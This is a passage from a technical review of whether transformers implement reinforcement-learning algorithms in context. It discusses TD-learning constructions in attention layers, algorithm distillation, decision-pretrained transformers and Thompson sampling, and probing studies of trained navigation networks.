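$$w_1 = \frac{1}{n}\,C\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\phi_{i-1}.$$

The formula doesn't include the next state or the discount. It is one step of gradient descent on an ordinary regression problem, with features as inputs and immediate rewards as targets. The block of $Q$ that handles next-state features has no effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues could set it to zero and still call the result one step of TD. The one-layer networks they trained also ended up without this block.

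One-layer results are therefore weak evidence for TD. The update is TD starting from zero, but a network that only predicts the next reward would compute the same update.

### Telling TD from its closest rival

The obvious alternative is full gradient descent on the squared TD error, known as the residual-gradient method. Wang and colleagues showed that the same architecture can run it if $Q$ has two more nonzero blocks:

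$$Q_{\text{RG}} = \begin{pmatrix} -C^\top & C^\top & 0 \\ C^\top & -C^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the example, TD and the residual-gradient method both give A the value 0 and B the value 1 after the first layer. In the second layer, both raise A to 0.9, but the residual-gradient method also lowers B to 0.19. The weights also differ, since the lower blocks of $Q$ are zero only for TD.

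The same architecture can implement other variants of TD. Changing the mask gives TD($\lambda$), which spreads each TD error over states the agent visited earlier. A version for average reward per step needs a second attention head and an extra row for storing intermediate results.

### What training finds

Wang and colleagues trained three linear attention layers that shared one set of weights, all trainable. The tasks were random variants of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which an agent moves forward along a row of states. Each task had its own transition probabilities, rewards, starting distribution and random set of four features per state.

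After 4,000 tasks, the weights closely matched the construction with $C$ equal to the identity matrix, up to scale. The researchers rescaled $P$ and $Q$ to allow for weight changes that leave the function the same, then averaged the weights over 30 random seeds. In $P$, only the bottom-right entry grew. In $Q$, the two blocks required for TD grew with opposite signs, and everything else stayed near zero, including the blocks that the residual-gradient method would use. Networks with two and four layers gave the same result.

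This is strong evidence that these networks run TD because it comes from their weights, rules out a specific alternative that the network could have implemented, and covers networks deep enough to bootstrap. Wang and colleagues report the same overall conclusion for layers with separate weights, for softmax attention, and for tasks based on CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart.

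The result is also cleaner than the one for regression, where deeper networks went beyond plain gradient descent by transforming their inputs from layer to layer. The networks trained on Boyan's chain left their features almost unchanged. The reason for this difference is unclear.

As in regression, the match also predicts a failure on larger features, though not on larger rewards. If every feature in the example doubles, the effective step size becomes 4. The estimate for B then goes from 0 to 4 and then to −8, although the correct value is still 1.

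TD did not emerge when every task had the same transition probabilities and starting distribution, or when every task had the same features. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks have to be difficult enough. A likely explanation is that if the transitions never change, training can store them in the weights, so the network doesn't need to work them out from the prompt. Similarly, one-layer regression networks matched gradient descent only when training included enough different tasks.

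As in regression, the prompt format also makes the problem easier, because every token already pairs a state with the next state and includes the discount.

### Did the network copy the algorithm that trained it?

Wang and colleagues trained their networks with TD as well, using the network's own estimate of the next state's value in each training target. So TD appears in both the outer loop (training) and the inner loop (the forward pass), which raises the suspicion that one produced the other.

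The outer loop rewarded the transformer only for good estimates, not for imitating TD. But it could still have encouraged TD less directly, for example by favoring solutions that bootstrap because the training targets do.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests this by comparing TD training with Monte Carlo training, which uses no bootstrapping. The Monte Carlo target was the discounted sum of rewards over 200 simulated steps from the query state. The network applied one layer 30 times, and each of the 20 runs used 20,000 tasks. Both methods led to the TD weights, with similar-looking small deviations from the construction. A network can therefore learn to bootstrap in its forward pass even when its training doesn't use bootstrapping.

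The training prompts in that experiment were artificial, however. They listed every state exactly once and gave the average features of the next state in place of a sampled next state. If $r$ is the vector of rewards and $T$ the matrix of transition probabilities, each layer then computes

$$v \leftarrow r + \gamma T v.$$

Textbooks call this iterative policy evaluation, a method for problems with known transition probabilities, whereas TD learns from samples. The same weights perform batch TD when the prompt contains sampled transitions, and the trained networks estimated values more accurately as such prompts grew longer. But the networks did not have to handle sampling noise during training.

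### What the proofs establish about training

The experiments show that training finds TD weights, and several theorems try to explain why. Wang and colleagues studied a single layer and the average training update. They assumed that the features are independent of the rest of the task, and that reordering the features or flipping their signs doesn't change their distribution. Under these conditions, there is a family of weights that training never leaves once it has entered. A layer in this family estimates the value of the query state as

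$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(a\,\phi_{i-1} + b\,\gamma\phi_i)^\top\phi_{\text{query}}$$

for some numbers $a$ and $b$.

The family is broader than TD. Setting $b = 0$ gives one TD step from zero, $b = -a$ gives one step of the residual-gradient method, and $a = b = 0$ gives a network that always outputs zero. The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches this family, or that it converges to TD within it. It also covers only the one-layer case, where no bootstrapping occurs.

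The 2025 follow-up proves that, for the TD weights, the size of the average training update approaches zero as the number of layers grows without limit, under both TD and Monte Carlo training. An average update of zero means that training has no tendency to move the weights in any direction. Because the size can't be negative, the paper calls the TD weights a global minimizer. The theorem assumes that all layers share the same weights, that many of those weights are fixed at zero, and that the prompts are the artificial ones that list every state.

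An update of zero would normally show only that training could stop there. The case for the TD weights is stronger here because their estimates approach the exact values as depth increases. After $L$ layers, the error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest value, or about 4% of that value for 30 layers and a discount of 0.9.

But TD is only one of the possible minimizers. The residual-gradient method with small enough steps would also reach the exact values on such prompts, so accuracy at unlimited depth can't explain why training leads to TD. Speed might explain it. Wang and colleagues note that TD usually works better than the simple residual-gradient method in practice, and a network with few layers would benefit from the faster algorithm. No theorem yet shows that speed decides the outcome.

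### TD with softmax attention

*Beyond Linear Attention* extends the construction to softmax attention. The resulting algorithm is a new variant that the paper calls weighted softmax TD. If $x(s)$ stands for the features of state $s$ and $\delta_k$ for the TD error of transition $k$, each layer performs

$$\hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} K_k(s)\,\delta_k, \qquad K_k(s) = \frac{\exp\left(x(s)^\top x(S_{k-1})\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(x(s)^\top x(S_{m-1})\right)}.$$

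Each token has two spare entries, one for the current value estimate and one for the discounted estimate of the next state. The layer computes the TD error by adding the reward to the next state's discounted estimate and subtracting the current estimate. It then updates every estimate by a weighted average of the TD errors, with more weight on transitions that start from similar states. A fixed shift operation moves estimates from each token to the one before it. A researcher probing for this version should therefore look for the value estimates, which the linear construction never stores for the states in the prompt.

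Softmax makes the update less precise because it gives every transition some weight. In the two-state example, each state's features score 1 against themselves and 0 against the other state's, so about 73% of each state's weight goes to its own transition. The first layer therefore gives A and B values of 0.27 and 0.73 instead of 0 and 1.

The convergence proof requires this mixing to be small. With a discount of 0.9, every state must put more than 95% of its weight on transitions that start from that same state. If two states are equally common, each state's match with itself must exceed its match with the other by about 3. Even then, the theorem's error bound shrinks slowly, taking at least 14 layers to halve, and it levels off at a value that depends on the length of the prompt.

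The paper opens with a graph showing that a 15-layer softmax transformer estimates values more accurately as its prompt grows, averaged over 300 random tasks. The researchers set the network's weights by hand, so the graph is evidence that suitable weights exist but doesn't test whether training produces them.

The training experiment is smaller, with three layers that share weights, 3,000 tasks and five seeds. The researchers fixed some weights so that the layers could not overwrite the features or rewards, and they built in the shift operation. The learned weights had the expected signs for computing a TD error, and attention concentrated on matching states. But the paper shows the weights from the point in training when they most resembled the construction. This is some evidence that training leads to TD, but a match at the end of training, with no weights fixed, would be stronger evidence.

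The paper also proves that its weights are a global minimizer in the same sense as before. The proof again assumes shared layers with most weights fixed at zero, and it lets the prompt become infinitely long before the number of layers grows. For finite prompts, the bound contains the term $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}/n$ for $L$ layers and $n$ transitions. With 15 layers and a discount of 0.9, the numerator is about $10^{15}$, so the bound is probably too large to be useful for a network like the one in the graph.

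### One update per generated token

A single layer can bootstrap if the network runs repeatedly and receives its earlier results as input. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) constructed such a network in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*. Chain of thought means letting a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

The prompt contains the transitions and an extra token holding the current value weights $w$. The layer performs one batch TD update and outputs the new weights as the next token, which joins the prompt for the next run. In the two-state example, the successive tokens hold the values $(0, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.9, 1)$. These estimates match those in the layered version, but each one appears in the output.

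Generating more steps reduces the network's error only up to a point. Xie and colleagues measured the error relative to the solution that TD would reach with unlimited data. They proved that it falls by at least a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of transitions in the prompt.

The training evidence is fairly good. Xie and colleagues trained the layer on 5,000 variants of Boyan's chain, with 16 generated steps per prompt and every weight free to change. Over 10 seeds, the blocks that the construction needs grew, while the others stayed small. So for linear attention, the paper supports the claims that suitable weights exist and that training finds them.

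Its theorem about training is narrower than the experiment. The theorem shows that the TD weights are a global minimizer as the number of steps approaches infinity, but it fixes most weights at zero and assumes that all the training data comes from a single task. A network trained on a single task gains little by learning from its prompt, and in the earlier experiments TD did not emerge when the transitions stayed the same. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why varied tasks matter.

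The term "chain of thought" may also suggest more than the result supports, because the generated tokens are exact vectors of numbers rather than the words a language model generates. A language model that reasons in text would have to write down its value estimates, or keep them in some other form, for anything similar to work.

### From estimating values to improving a policy

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) constructed one-layer networks for two methods that improve the agent's policy as well as evaluating it. SARSA applies TD to the value of each action in each state, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods keep a separate policy, the actor, and adjust it with TD errors from a value estimate, the critic.

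The network receives the current parameters and a short record of the agent's experience, and outputs the parameters after one update. An ordinary program then acts with the new parameters, collects more experience and calls the network again. One layer is enough for bootstrapping here too, because the prompt includes the current estimates.

Liang and Lai tested trained networks on 100 new random tasks with nine states and four actions. The networks' performance started near random, stayed close to that of the real algorithms as it rose, and came near that of an ideal policy. The real algorithms also fell short of the ideal policy, so the networks did not cause the remaining gap. The SARSA network also worked on a different kind of task, in which the agent has to walk around a cliff. It matched the real algorithm to two decimals and found the shortest safe path.

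These results show that a forward pass can serve as a working update rule for control, but the surrounding program selects the actions and builds the prompts. In the actor-critic version, the program also calculates how the probability of each action depends on the policy's parameters. When the trained network received raw policy features instead, it no longer reproduced the exact update for the actor.

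The experiments are weaker evidence about what training produces than those on policy evaluation, because the networks were trained to reproduce the output of SARSA or actor-critic. After 5,000 tasks, the relevant weights pointed in the same direction as those in the construction, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. Single-head softmax networks fell short of the algorithm they were trained to copy.

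The paper includes a convergence proof, which the work on TD lacks. It shows that training with infinitely small steps converges exponentially fast to a correct solution if the tasks are varied enough and the weights start close enough to one. The proof doesn't cover weights that start far from a solution. In the experiments, training succeeded when the weights started small and random, except for the blocks that the construction doesn't need, which started at zero.

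### What has been shown outside linear attention

The five papers support the first two claims about in-context algorithms to different degrees.

| Work | Suitable weights exist | Training arrives at them |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Proved for TD with linear attention | Yes, with all weights free |
| *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | Adds a proof that the estimates become exact with depth | Yes, even without TD in the outer loop |
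| *Beyond Linear Attention* | Proved for a TD variant with softmax attention | Partly, with some weights fixed |
| Xie and colleagues | Proved for one linear layer that runs repeatedly | Yes, with all weights free |
| Liang and Lai | Proved for SARSA and actor-critic with linear attention | Yes, but by imitating the algorithm |

None of them supports the third claim, that pretrained language models use such weights. All the networks were small, trained for the purpose, and given states as lists of numbers in a fixed format. The first four papers also share an author, Shangtong Zhang, and rely mostly on variants of Boyan's chain, so experiments by other groups on different tasks would add much to the evidence. For pretrained models, researchers have instead looked for TD-like signals in the activations of Llama, where they have no weights known to implement TD for comparison.

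## Do transformers trained on reinforcement-learning tasks learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm?

Transformers trained on reinforcement-learning tasks learn to improve at new tasks using the rewards in their prompts. There is much less evidence that they do so with a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most experiments measured only performance, on tasks similar enough for a simple rule to work. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked inside trained networks and found strategies tailored to the training tasks, with no sign of the textbook methods.

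These networks choose actions, whereas most of those studied in the work on temporal-difference learning only estimate values. They also have several layers, softmax attention and multilayer perceptrons, which makes it impractical to compare their weights with weights constructed to implement a known algorithm.

### Imitating a learner from start to finish

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate an agent while that agent was still learning. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, called the source algorithm, separately on many tasks. They saved every observation $o$, action $a$ and reward $r$, from the agent's first clumsy attempts to its final skilled ones. The transformer then trained on long excerpts from these histories. Its only job was to predict the next action, by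 minimising

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ stands for every earlier observation, action and reward, together with the current observation.

Each excerpt covers several episodes, or attempts at the task. The agent gets better over a history, so a model has to account for this improvement to predict the agent's later actions. Laskin and colleagues hypothesised that the model would learn the improvement step itself.

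At test time the model starts a new task with an empty prompt. Its weights stay fixed, while its own actions and the resulting rewards fill the prompt. The oldest entries drop out once the prompt is full.

The researchers chose tasks that an agent can't identify just by looking, so that it has to learn from rewards.

| Environment | What differs between tasks | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit: 100 choices among 10 arms | Which arms tend to pay | UCB |
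| Dark Room: a 9 by 9 grid | Position of an invisible goal | A3C, an actor-critic method |
| Dark Room (Hard): a 17 by 17 grid, one reward per episode | Position of an invisible goal | A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door: a 9 by 9 grid | Positions of an invisible key and door | A3C |
| Watermaze: a pool seen through colour images | Position of a hidden platform | DQN, which learns the value of each action |

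A bandit is a reinforcement-learning problem without states, like a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the estimated payout of arms it has tried less often, then picks the arm with the highest total. In the dark environments, the agent receives only its own coordinates and the rewards.

The distilled models improved over successive episodes in every environment. Laskin and colleagues compared them with RL², a method that trains a network by reinforcement learning to adapt across episodes, and treated its final performance after a billion training steps as a rough upper limit. The distilled models matched RL²'s final performance in the dark environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. They also performed nearly optimally on new tasks in Key-to-Door, which memorised solutions can't explain because training covered fewer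 than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks.

The variety of training tasks mattered here, as it did for regression. Models trained on 18 or fewer Key-to-Door tasks showed no in-context learning on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks showed some, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks did best.

The main control model had the same architecture and was trained on equally long excerpts, but these showed only expert behaviour. Its performance stayed flat or declined in Dark Room, the harder version of Dark Room, and Watermaze. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode at a random position, sometimes near the key. A long context is therefore not enough, and something about the histories of learning agents matters. Laskin and colleagues explain that the control model never saw exploration in training, so it can't explore when it has to find a new goal.

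### Does the copy learn faster than the original?

Laskin and colleagues also claim that the distilled model needs less experience than its source algorithm. They attribute this to how the training histories were saved, rather than to the model discovering a better learning rule. In the dark environments, 100 copies of the agent acted in parallel and shared what they learned, but the researchers saved each copy's history separately. When one copy has played 10 episodes, the shared policy has learned from about 1,000, so each saved history makes the source algorithm look far faster than it is.

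They got the same effect with a single agent by keeping only every tenth episode of its 2,000-episode history, which leaves 200 episodes in which the agent seems to learn ten times as fast. The model trained on these shortened histories learned new tasks much faster than the source algorithm did.

At test time, the model solves new tasks with less data than the source algorithm, using only its own few episodes. But it has already trained on about 2,000 closely related tasks, while the source algorithm starts every task from scratch. The source algorithm also ends up performing slightly better.

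### A simpler explanation for Dark Room

One critic argued that the distilled model may not have learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm, because the tasks are too similar and too easy. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal, so once the prompt contains a reward, it also contains the solution. A model could do well by going back to the position where an earlier episode reached a reward, and wandering around if no earlier episode had reached one.

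The rule doesn't require general planning or a careful balance between trying new things and using what has worked. The agent starts each 20-step episode in the centre of the room, at most eight steps from the goal. Each return to the goal also adds a fresh copy of the goal's position to the prompt before the old one drops out. The critic expected the real model to have learned this rule with some refinements, such as acting more clumsily when the prompt looks like a beginner's record.

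The same idea explains why the expert-only control fails. Experts reach the goal in every episode, so their rewards carry almost no information, and the control model can't learn from them to behave differently after an episode without a reward. The critic guessed that the model picks some goal position from its training data and keeps going there. This is compatible with the explanation from Laskin and colleagues, who also say that the control model doesn't explore. They and the critic disagree about whether the distilled model's exploration is part of a learning algorithm or only an imitation of an untrained agent.

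Several other results in the paper fit the simple rule. Learning first appeared when the context was about one episode long, which is long enough for the model to look up a reward from the previous episode. Contexts of two to four episodes were enough for nearly optimal performance. In another experiment, the researchers filled the prompt with the actions of agents at various stages of training. The expert-only model roughly maintained the level of play in the prompt, while the distilled model improved on it, and improved faster when the prompt came from a better agent. A better agent reaches the goal more often, so its record is more likely to reveal where the goal is.

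The rule as stated does not fully explain some results. In Key-to-Door, the model has to remember two positions and visit them in order. In Watermaze, it has to recognise a place from images, and there are infinitely many possible positions. In the bandit experiment, rewards came mostly from odd-numbered arms in training and mostly from even-numbered arms at test. The distilled model still did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and the expert-only model did poorly, so the distilled model had not merely stored where rewards usually are. But a model that tries various arms and returns to one that gave a reward would also pass this test.

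The critic would see strong evidence for a mesa-optimizer with a reasonably general learning algorithm if a model distilled only from Dark Room histories could learn a truly different kind of task from its prompt, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. The Key-to-Door result doesn't meet this standard, because that model trained on other Key-to-Door tasks.

### Do later distillation experiments rule it out?

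*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) later extended algorithm distillation to harder problems, using four simulated robots with continuous movements and episodes of up to 200 steps. One robot arm had to reach an unknown point, and another had to push an object from one unknown place to another. A two-dimensional runner had to match an unknown speed, and a four-legged robot had to run in an unknown direction. The distilled models learned new tasks of each kind from their own experience.

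The rule of going back to the last rewarded position can't explain all of these results, because it doesn't produce the right running speed. A broader rule can explain them: the model could estimate what is hidden about the task from the rewards, then carry out a skill it learned in training. Within each family, the tasks differ only in one or two hidden quantities, such as a position, a speed or a direction. The transformer did worse than Mamba, a recurrent architecture, in all four families, and was the weakest of all the methods compared on the four-legged robot.

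*Vintix* (2025) trains a single model on several domains at once. It also uses artificial learning histories, which earlier researchers made by adding noise to a skilled agent's actions. According to the paper, that earlier work found that such histories can also lead to in-context learning. This weakens the case that the model copies the source algorithm's update rule, because no learning algorithm produced the improvement in those histories. The model could instead have learned that later behaviour is better than earlier behaviour and that rewards show what to aim for.

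The evidence on artificial histories is mixed, though. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on them in a version of Dark Room with safety costs, and the model failed on tasks outside the training distribution. The paper attributes this to the absence of real learning dynamics in the data. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that distilled models tend to reproduce their source algorithm's inefficient behaviour. This suggests that they imitate more of the source than the simple rule requires, but a model that acts inefficiently whenever its prompt shows inefficient behaviour would produce the same result.

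This question is hard to settle in practice because a more demanding task may take many more episodes than a prompt can hold. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) compresses older experience into a fixed-size memory, and generally matches or exceeds the original method with much shorter contexts. This makes longer tasks feasible but doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

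### Training on the best action instead

Lee and colleagues introduced another method, the decision-pretrained transformer, in 2023. Its training prompts also contain a record of an agent's actions and rewards, but the model predicts the best action in a given state, called the query state, rather than the agent's next action. The record can come from any agent, even one that acts at random, but the researchers have to know the best action in every training task.

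In theory, such a model would perform Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method for bandits, if it were perfectly trained and sampled its actions from its output probabilities. The loss is lowest when the probability the model assigns to each action equals the probability that the action is best, given the record. Thompson sampling chooses actions with these same probabilities, so it tries uncertain options fairly often at first and settles on the best one as evidence builds up.

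Suppose there are two arms, A and B. Either A gives a reward 80% of the time and B 20%, or the reverse, and both cases are equally common in training.

| Record so far | Probability that A is the better arm |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 |
| A paid | 0.8 |
| A paid twice | 0.94 |
| A paid, then A did not pay | 0.5 |
| A did not pay, then A paid | 0.5 |

After A yields one reward, an ideally trained model chooses A with probability 0.8. This exploration follows from predicting the best action under uncertainty, so nobody needs to program it.

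### What the theory of imitation proves

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, treat algorithm distillation and decision pretraining as forms of imitation. In both, one algorithm collects the record and an expert labels each step with an action. Lin and colleagues prove that the trained model approximates the expert's average choice given the record. In algorithm distillation, the expert is the source algorithm, so the model approximates that algorithm. In decision pretraining, the expert knows the task, and averaging its choices over the tasks that fit the record gives Thompson sampling.

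The theorem bounds the difference in total reward between the model and the algorithm it approximates. For $T$ steps and $n$ training records, with rewards between $-1$ and 1, the difference is at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many distinct policies the network can express, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best of them is from the target. $\mathcal{R}$ measures how much the records differ from those that the target algorithm would produce. It equals 1 for algorithm distillation, where the two are the same.

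For distillation, the theorem predicts a copy about as good as its source. Lin and colleagues say that if the source performs badly, the copy can't be expected to do well. This fits the explanation above for the faster learning, because the model imitated an edited history that showed faster learning than the source.

The factor $T^2$ makes the bound weak. For 200 steps, $T^2$ is 40,000, while the total reward can't differ by more than 400. The theorem also concerns the network that fits the training data best and doesn't prove that gradient descent finds that network.

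To show that $\varepsilon$ can be small, Lin and colleagues constructed transformers that approximate three algorithms. These transformers replace the softmax in attention with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

| Algorithm | Problem | Number of layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | Bandits whose payouts depend linearly on features of each action | Grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Thompson sampling | The same, with normally distributed weights and noise | Grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ |
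| UCB-VI | Markov decision processes with a limited number of states | $2H + 8$ for episodes of $H$ steps |

LinUCB estimates the payouts by ridge regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The constructed network solves the regression with accelerated gradient descent, so this work builds on the constructions for regression. Wang and colleagues criticised it for its complicated construction. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) have since proved in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that transformers can approximate a very broad class of interactive algorithms, including Q-learning and active learning, so we learn little about a trained model from a construction for any one of them.

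Lin and colleagues also trained eight-layer networks on 200-step bandit problems. A network distilled from LinUCB did about as well as LinUCB. A network trained on the best actions did about as well as Thompson sampling, although UCB did better than both on that problem. The second result is informative because the theory predicted that the network would learn Thompson sampling rather than UCB. However, the comparison measured only how much reward each method missed, and different algorithms can miss the same amount.

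### Do these models really do Thompson sampling?

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested the theoretical claim more directly by looking at action probabilities. They derived two conditions that any Bayesian method of this kind must meet, whatever its prior.

The first is that records with the same evidence must lead to the same choices. In the example with two arms, one payout and one failure leave the probability at 0.5 in either order. If the payouts are normally distributed with known noise, rewards of 1 and 3 from an arm must have the same effect as two rewards of 2, because only the number of rewards and their sum matter.

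The second condition is that the probabilities must not drift on average when the model predicts its own future. After one payout from A, the probability that A is better is 0.8. Under these beliefs, a second try of A pays with probability 0.68. A payout would raise the probability to 0.94, and a failure would lower it to 0.5:

$$0.68 \times 0.94 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

A standard decision-pretrained transformer doesn't predict rewards, so it can't generate its own future. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that do. All three kinds of model violated the first condition in every bandit setting the researchers tried, and the two variants also violated the second. The violations occurred even when the models' performance closely followed that of Thompson sampling, and forcing a model to ignore the order of the record did not remove them.

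With enough data, a statistical test can detect even a small systematic deviation, so these models may still be close to Thompson sampling. But they do not run it exactly, and their similar performance was not enough to show that they did.

Wu and colleagues propose a better behavioural test, which uses records on which the candidate algorithms make very different choices. Researchers would select these records before examining the model. If the model's distance from one candidate is less than half the distance between any two candidates, that candidate is the only closest match. Wu and colleagues note that this finds the closest policy on their list but doesn't identify a unique internal algorithm. To do that, researchers have to examine the model's activations.

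### Opening a trained network

Fang and Rajan trained small, three-layer decision-pretrained transformers on two kinds of navigation task. One was a 5 by 5 grid in which the goal's position changed from task to task. The other was a maze shaped like a seven-level binary tree, with a goal at the end of one branch. In the maze, the network could stay in place or move to the parent node or either child. The training mazes had some branches missing, and the held-out test maze was the complete tree with 127 states.

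The network receives each state as a vector of ten random numbers instead of coordinates. Nearby states have similar vectors, and every task uses new ones. In a test task, the network therefore cannot recognise any state from training, and has to work out the layout from the record of an agent that wanders mostly at random. Each move in the record is one token containing the old state, the action, the new state and the reward. The query token comes last and contains only the current state.

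On the grid, the network nearly reached its best performance when given a record with a single reward. Fang and Rajan compared it with two versions of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by TD updates. Both versions trained on the same record until they converged, and both performed worse than the network.

In the mazes, the network did much better than simple Q-learning from states that the wandering agent had visited only after its last reward, on the way out from the goal. Q-learning had seen no move from those states back towards the goal, so it assigned them no value. The network did better apparently because it had learned in training that moves can be reversed. From states that the agent had visited before a reward, simple Q-learning did about as well as the network.

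The network also took shortcuts on the grid. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the network chose the shortest route in over 60% of trials, compared with 2% for random choices. The shortest route often passed through states missing from the record. An algorithm that only assigns values to recorded moves could not find these shortcuts.

### Looking for values and plans

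Fang and Rajan first tested whether the network stores the value of the current state, as a value-based method would. They trained linear probes on the query token and checked them on new tasks. The query token is a sensible place to look because the TD constructions also put the value estimate there.

If the goal is $d$ moves away, the value of a state under the best policy is $\gamma^d$. A probe could read this value quite accurately on the grid, but it was even more accurate when straight-line distance replaced the number of moves. For a goal one step up and one step to the right, the two distances are 2 and 1.41, which give 0.64 and 0.73 with a discount of $\gamma = 0.8$. The network can't move diagonally, so 0.73 is not the correct value. The better fit with straight-line distance suggests that the probe was picking up a map of the grid.

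In the mazes, the probe read values reliably only within two or three steps of the goal. Two ends of the tree can be 12 steps apart, so a signal this short-ranged can't guide the network through the maze. With a discount of 0.8, which would keep the signal useful over longer distances, the probe explained at most 53% of the variation.

A failed linear probe doesn't rule out values stored in a more complicated form. These networks were also trained to output the best action, which doesn't require computing a value, whereas the networks that learned TD had to output values. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

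Fang and Rajan next tested for planning. A model-based method uses what it knows about the environment to trace a route from the current state to the goal, so it needs information about the states in between. They measured how strongly each token in the record influenced the choice of action. Tokens near the current state and near the goal had a strong influence, while those in between had little or none. They then blocked the query token from attending to any token that involved a particular state, one layer at a time. Blocking the intermediate states left the choices intact in both kinds of task.

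### Finding the direction of the goal

On the grid, Fang and Rajan propose that the network turns the record into a map, computes the direction from the current state to the goal, and moves that way. If the agent is at $(1, 1)$ and the goal is at $(4, 3)$, that direction is about 34 degrees, so the network should move right.

The evidence for the map is that the activations for different states form a grid-like arrangement as the record grows, even without any rewards. The same position also produces similar activations in different tasks, although the input vectors have nothing in common. By the second layer, a linear probe can recover the current state's coordinates to within one square and accurately read the angle to the goal.

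Blocking the query token's attention to individual parts of the record helped locate the computation. It made little difference in the first and third layers, but in the second, performance dropped when the query could not attend to tokens near the current state or near the goal, the two positions the network needs to compute an angle. Attention among the record's own tokens was mostly local in the first layer and more spread out in the second, as one would expect if the network first joins neighbouring moves and then builds the larger map.

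This strategy explains the shortcuts, since the direction of the goal doesn't depend on the route in the record. It also implies that the network would steer the agent into a wall between it and the goal, while Q-learning would go around the wall if the record contained a way. The grids in this study had no walls, so adding them could show how far the strategy departs from general reinforcement learning.

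### Marking the path through a maze

A different strategy works in the tree mazes. Of the 127 states, only the 6 on the path from the root down to the goal require a move to a child. From almost all the others, the best move is back to the parent. The network tended strongly to move to the parent, and did so by default when the researchers removed the rewards from the record.

Fang and Rajan suggest that the network's first layers mark the recorded moves on the path between the root and the goal, starting at the goal and working outwards. At the end, the network checks whether any marked token contains the current state. If one does, the network reads the correct turn from it. Otherwise, it moves to the parent.

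The test of this account concerns the last layer when the agent is on the path. The researchers restricted which tokens the query could attend to there:

| Tokens available to the query in the last layer | Effect on the choice of action |
|---|---|
| All moves that involve the current state | None |
| Only those on the path, towards the goal | None |
| Only those on the path, away from the goal | None |
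| Only those off the path | Choices get worse |

A move away from the goal is enough because the network also stores the reverse of each move. For example, the token for a step from a left child up to its parent also encodes that the way back is "left". Probes could read both this reverse action and the path marking from the record's tokens. They could read the marking in earlier layers for moves close to the goal and those furthest from it, but only in later layers for moves in between. That order fits a process that spreads outwards from the goal and needs more steps to decide the moves in between.

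The tokens of the record therefore serve as working memory, as they do in the TD constructions. Each token in those constructions holds its current TD error, whereas here the network stores a position and an angle in one case and a mark and a reverse action in the other.

### How far does this contradict earlier conclusions?

Earlier researchers, including Jane Wang and colleagues in 2016 and Ritter and colleagues in 2018, studied the behaviour of networks trained on many reinforcement-learning tasks and suggested that they plan with a model of the environment. Fang and Rajan's networks also behave as if they plan, taking new shortcuts and reaching the goal after one reward. But they don't use the states along the route when they choose an action, so behaviour that looks like planning is weak evidence that a network is planning.

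The earlier conclusions may still hold for the earlier networks. The 2016 work trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, and Fang and Rajan accept that other settings may produce more typical planning.

Their own conclusion also depends on what counts as planning. They looked for planning in the query token, which the network receives only after the record is complete. In the mazes, the network has by then already traced the path backwards from the goal, which is much like planning in advance. Value-based methods also pass information backwards from a reward. The network seems to run neither Q-learning nor a route search at decision time, but whether its strategy lies outside both families depends partly on how they are defined.

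The two strategies are also well-supported hypotheses, not complete descriptions. The probes show that the angle and the path marking are present, and the attention tests show where the network needs information from the record, but the study did not swap these quantities between tasks. If the strategies are right, replacing the stored angle with one from another task should make the network head in the new direction, and marking a token that lies off the path should make it turn there instead of going back to the parent. Fang and Rajan also analysed only the best-performing network for each kind of task, so networks from other random starts may work differently. A six-layer version did arrange its activations similarly and rely on the same parts of the record.

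There is much less evidence from inside models trained by algorithm distillation. Laskin and colleagues published attention maps showing that the model attends to several past episodes when it chooses an action. Almost any explanation would predict that, including a simple rule of returning to the last reward. Fang and Rajan's network did something similar to that rule in a grid much like a small Dark Room. It found where the reward had been and headed there, but it first had to build a map from unfamiliar codes, which is a real form of learning from the prompt. Their network was also trained on the best actions instead of learning histories, so a distilled model may have learned something different. The same probes and attention tests would work on a distilled model in Dark Room, and swapping the position of a remembered reward would test the simple rule directly.

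## Do pretrained language models learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent?

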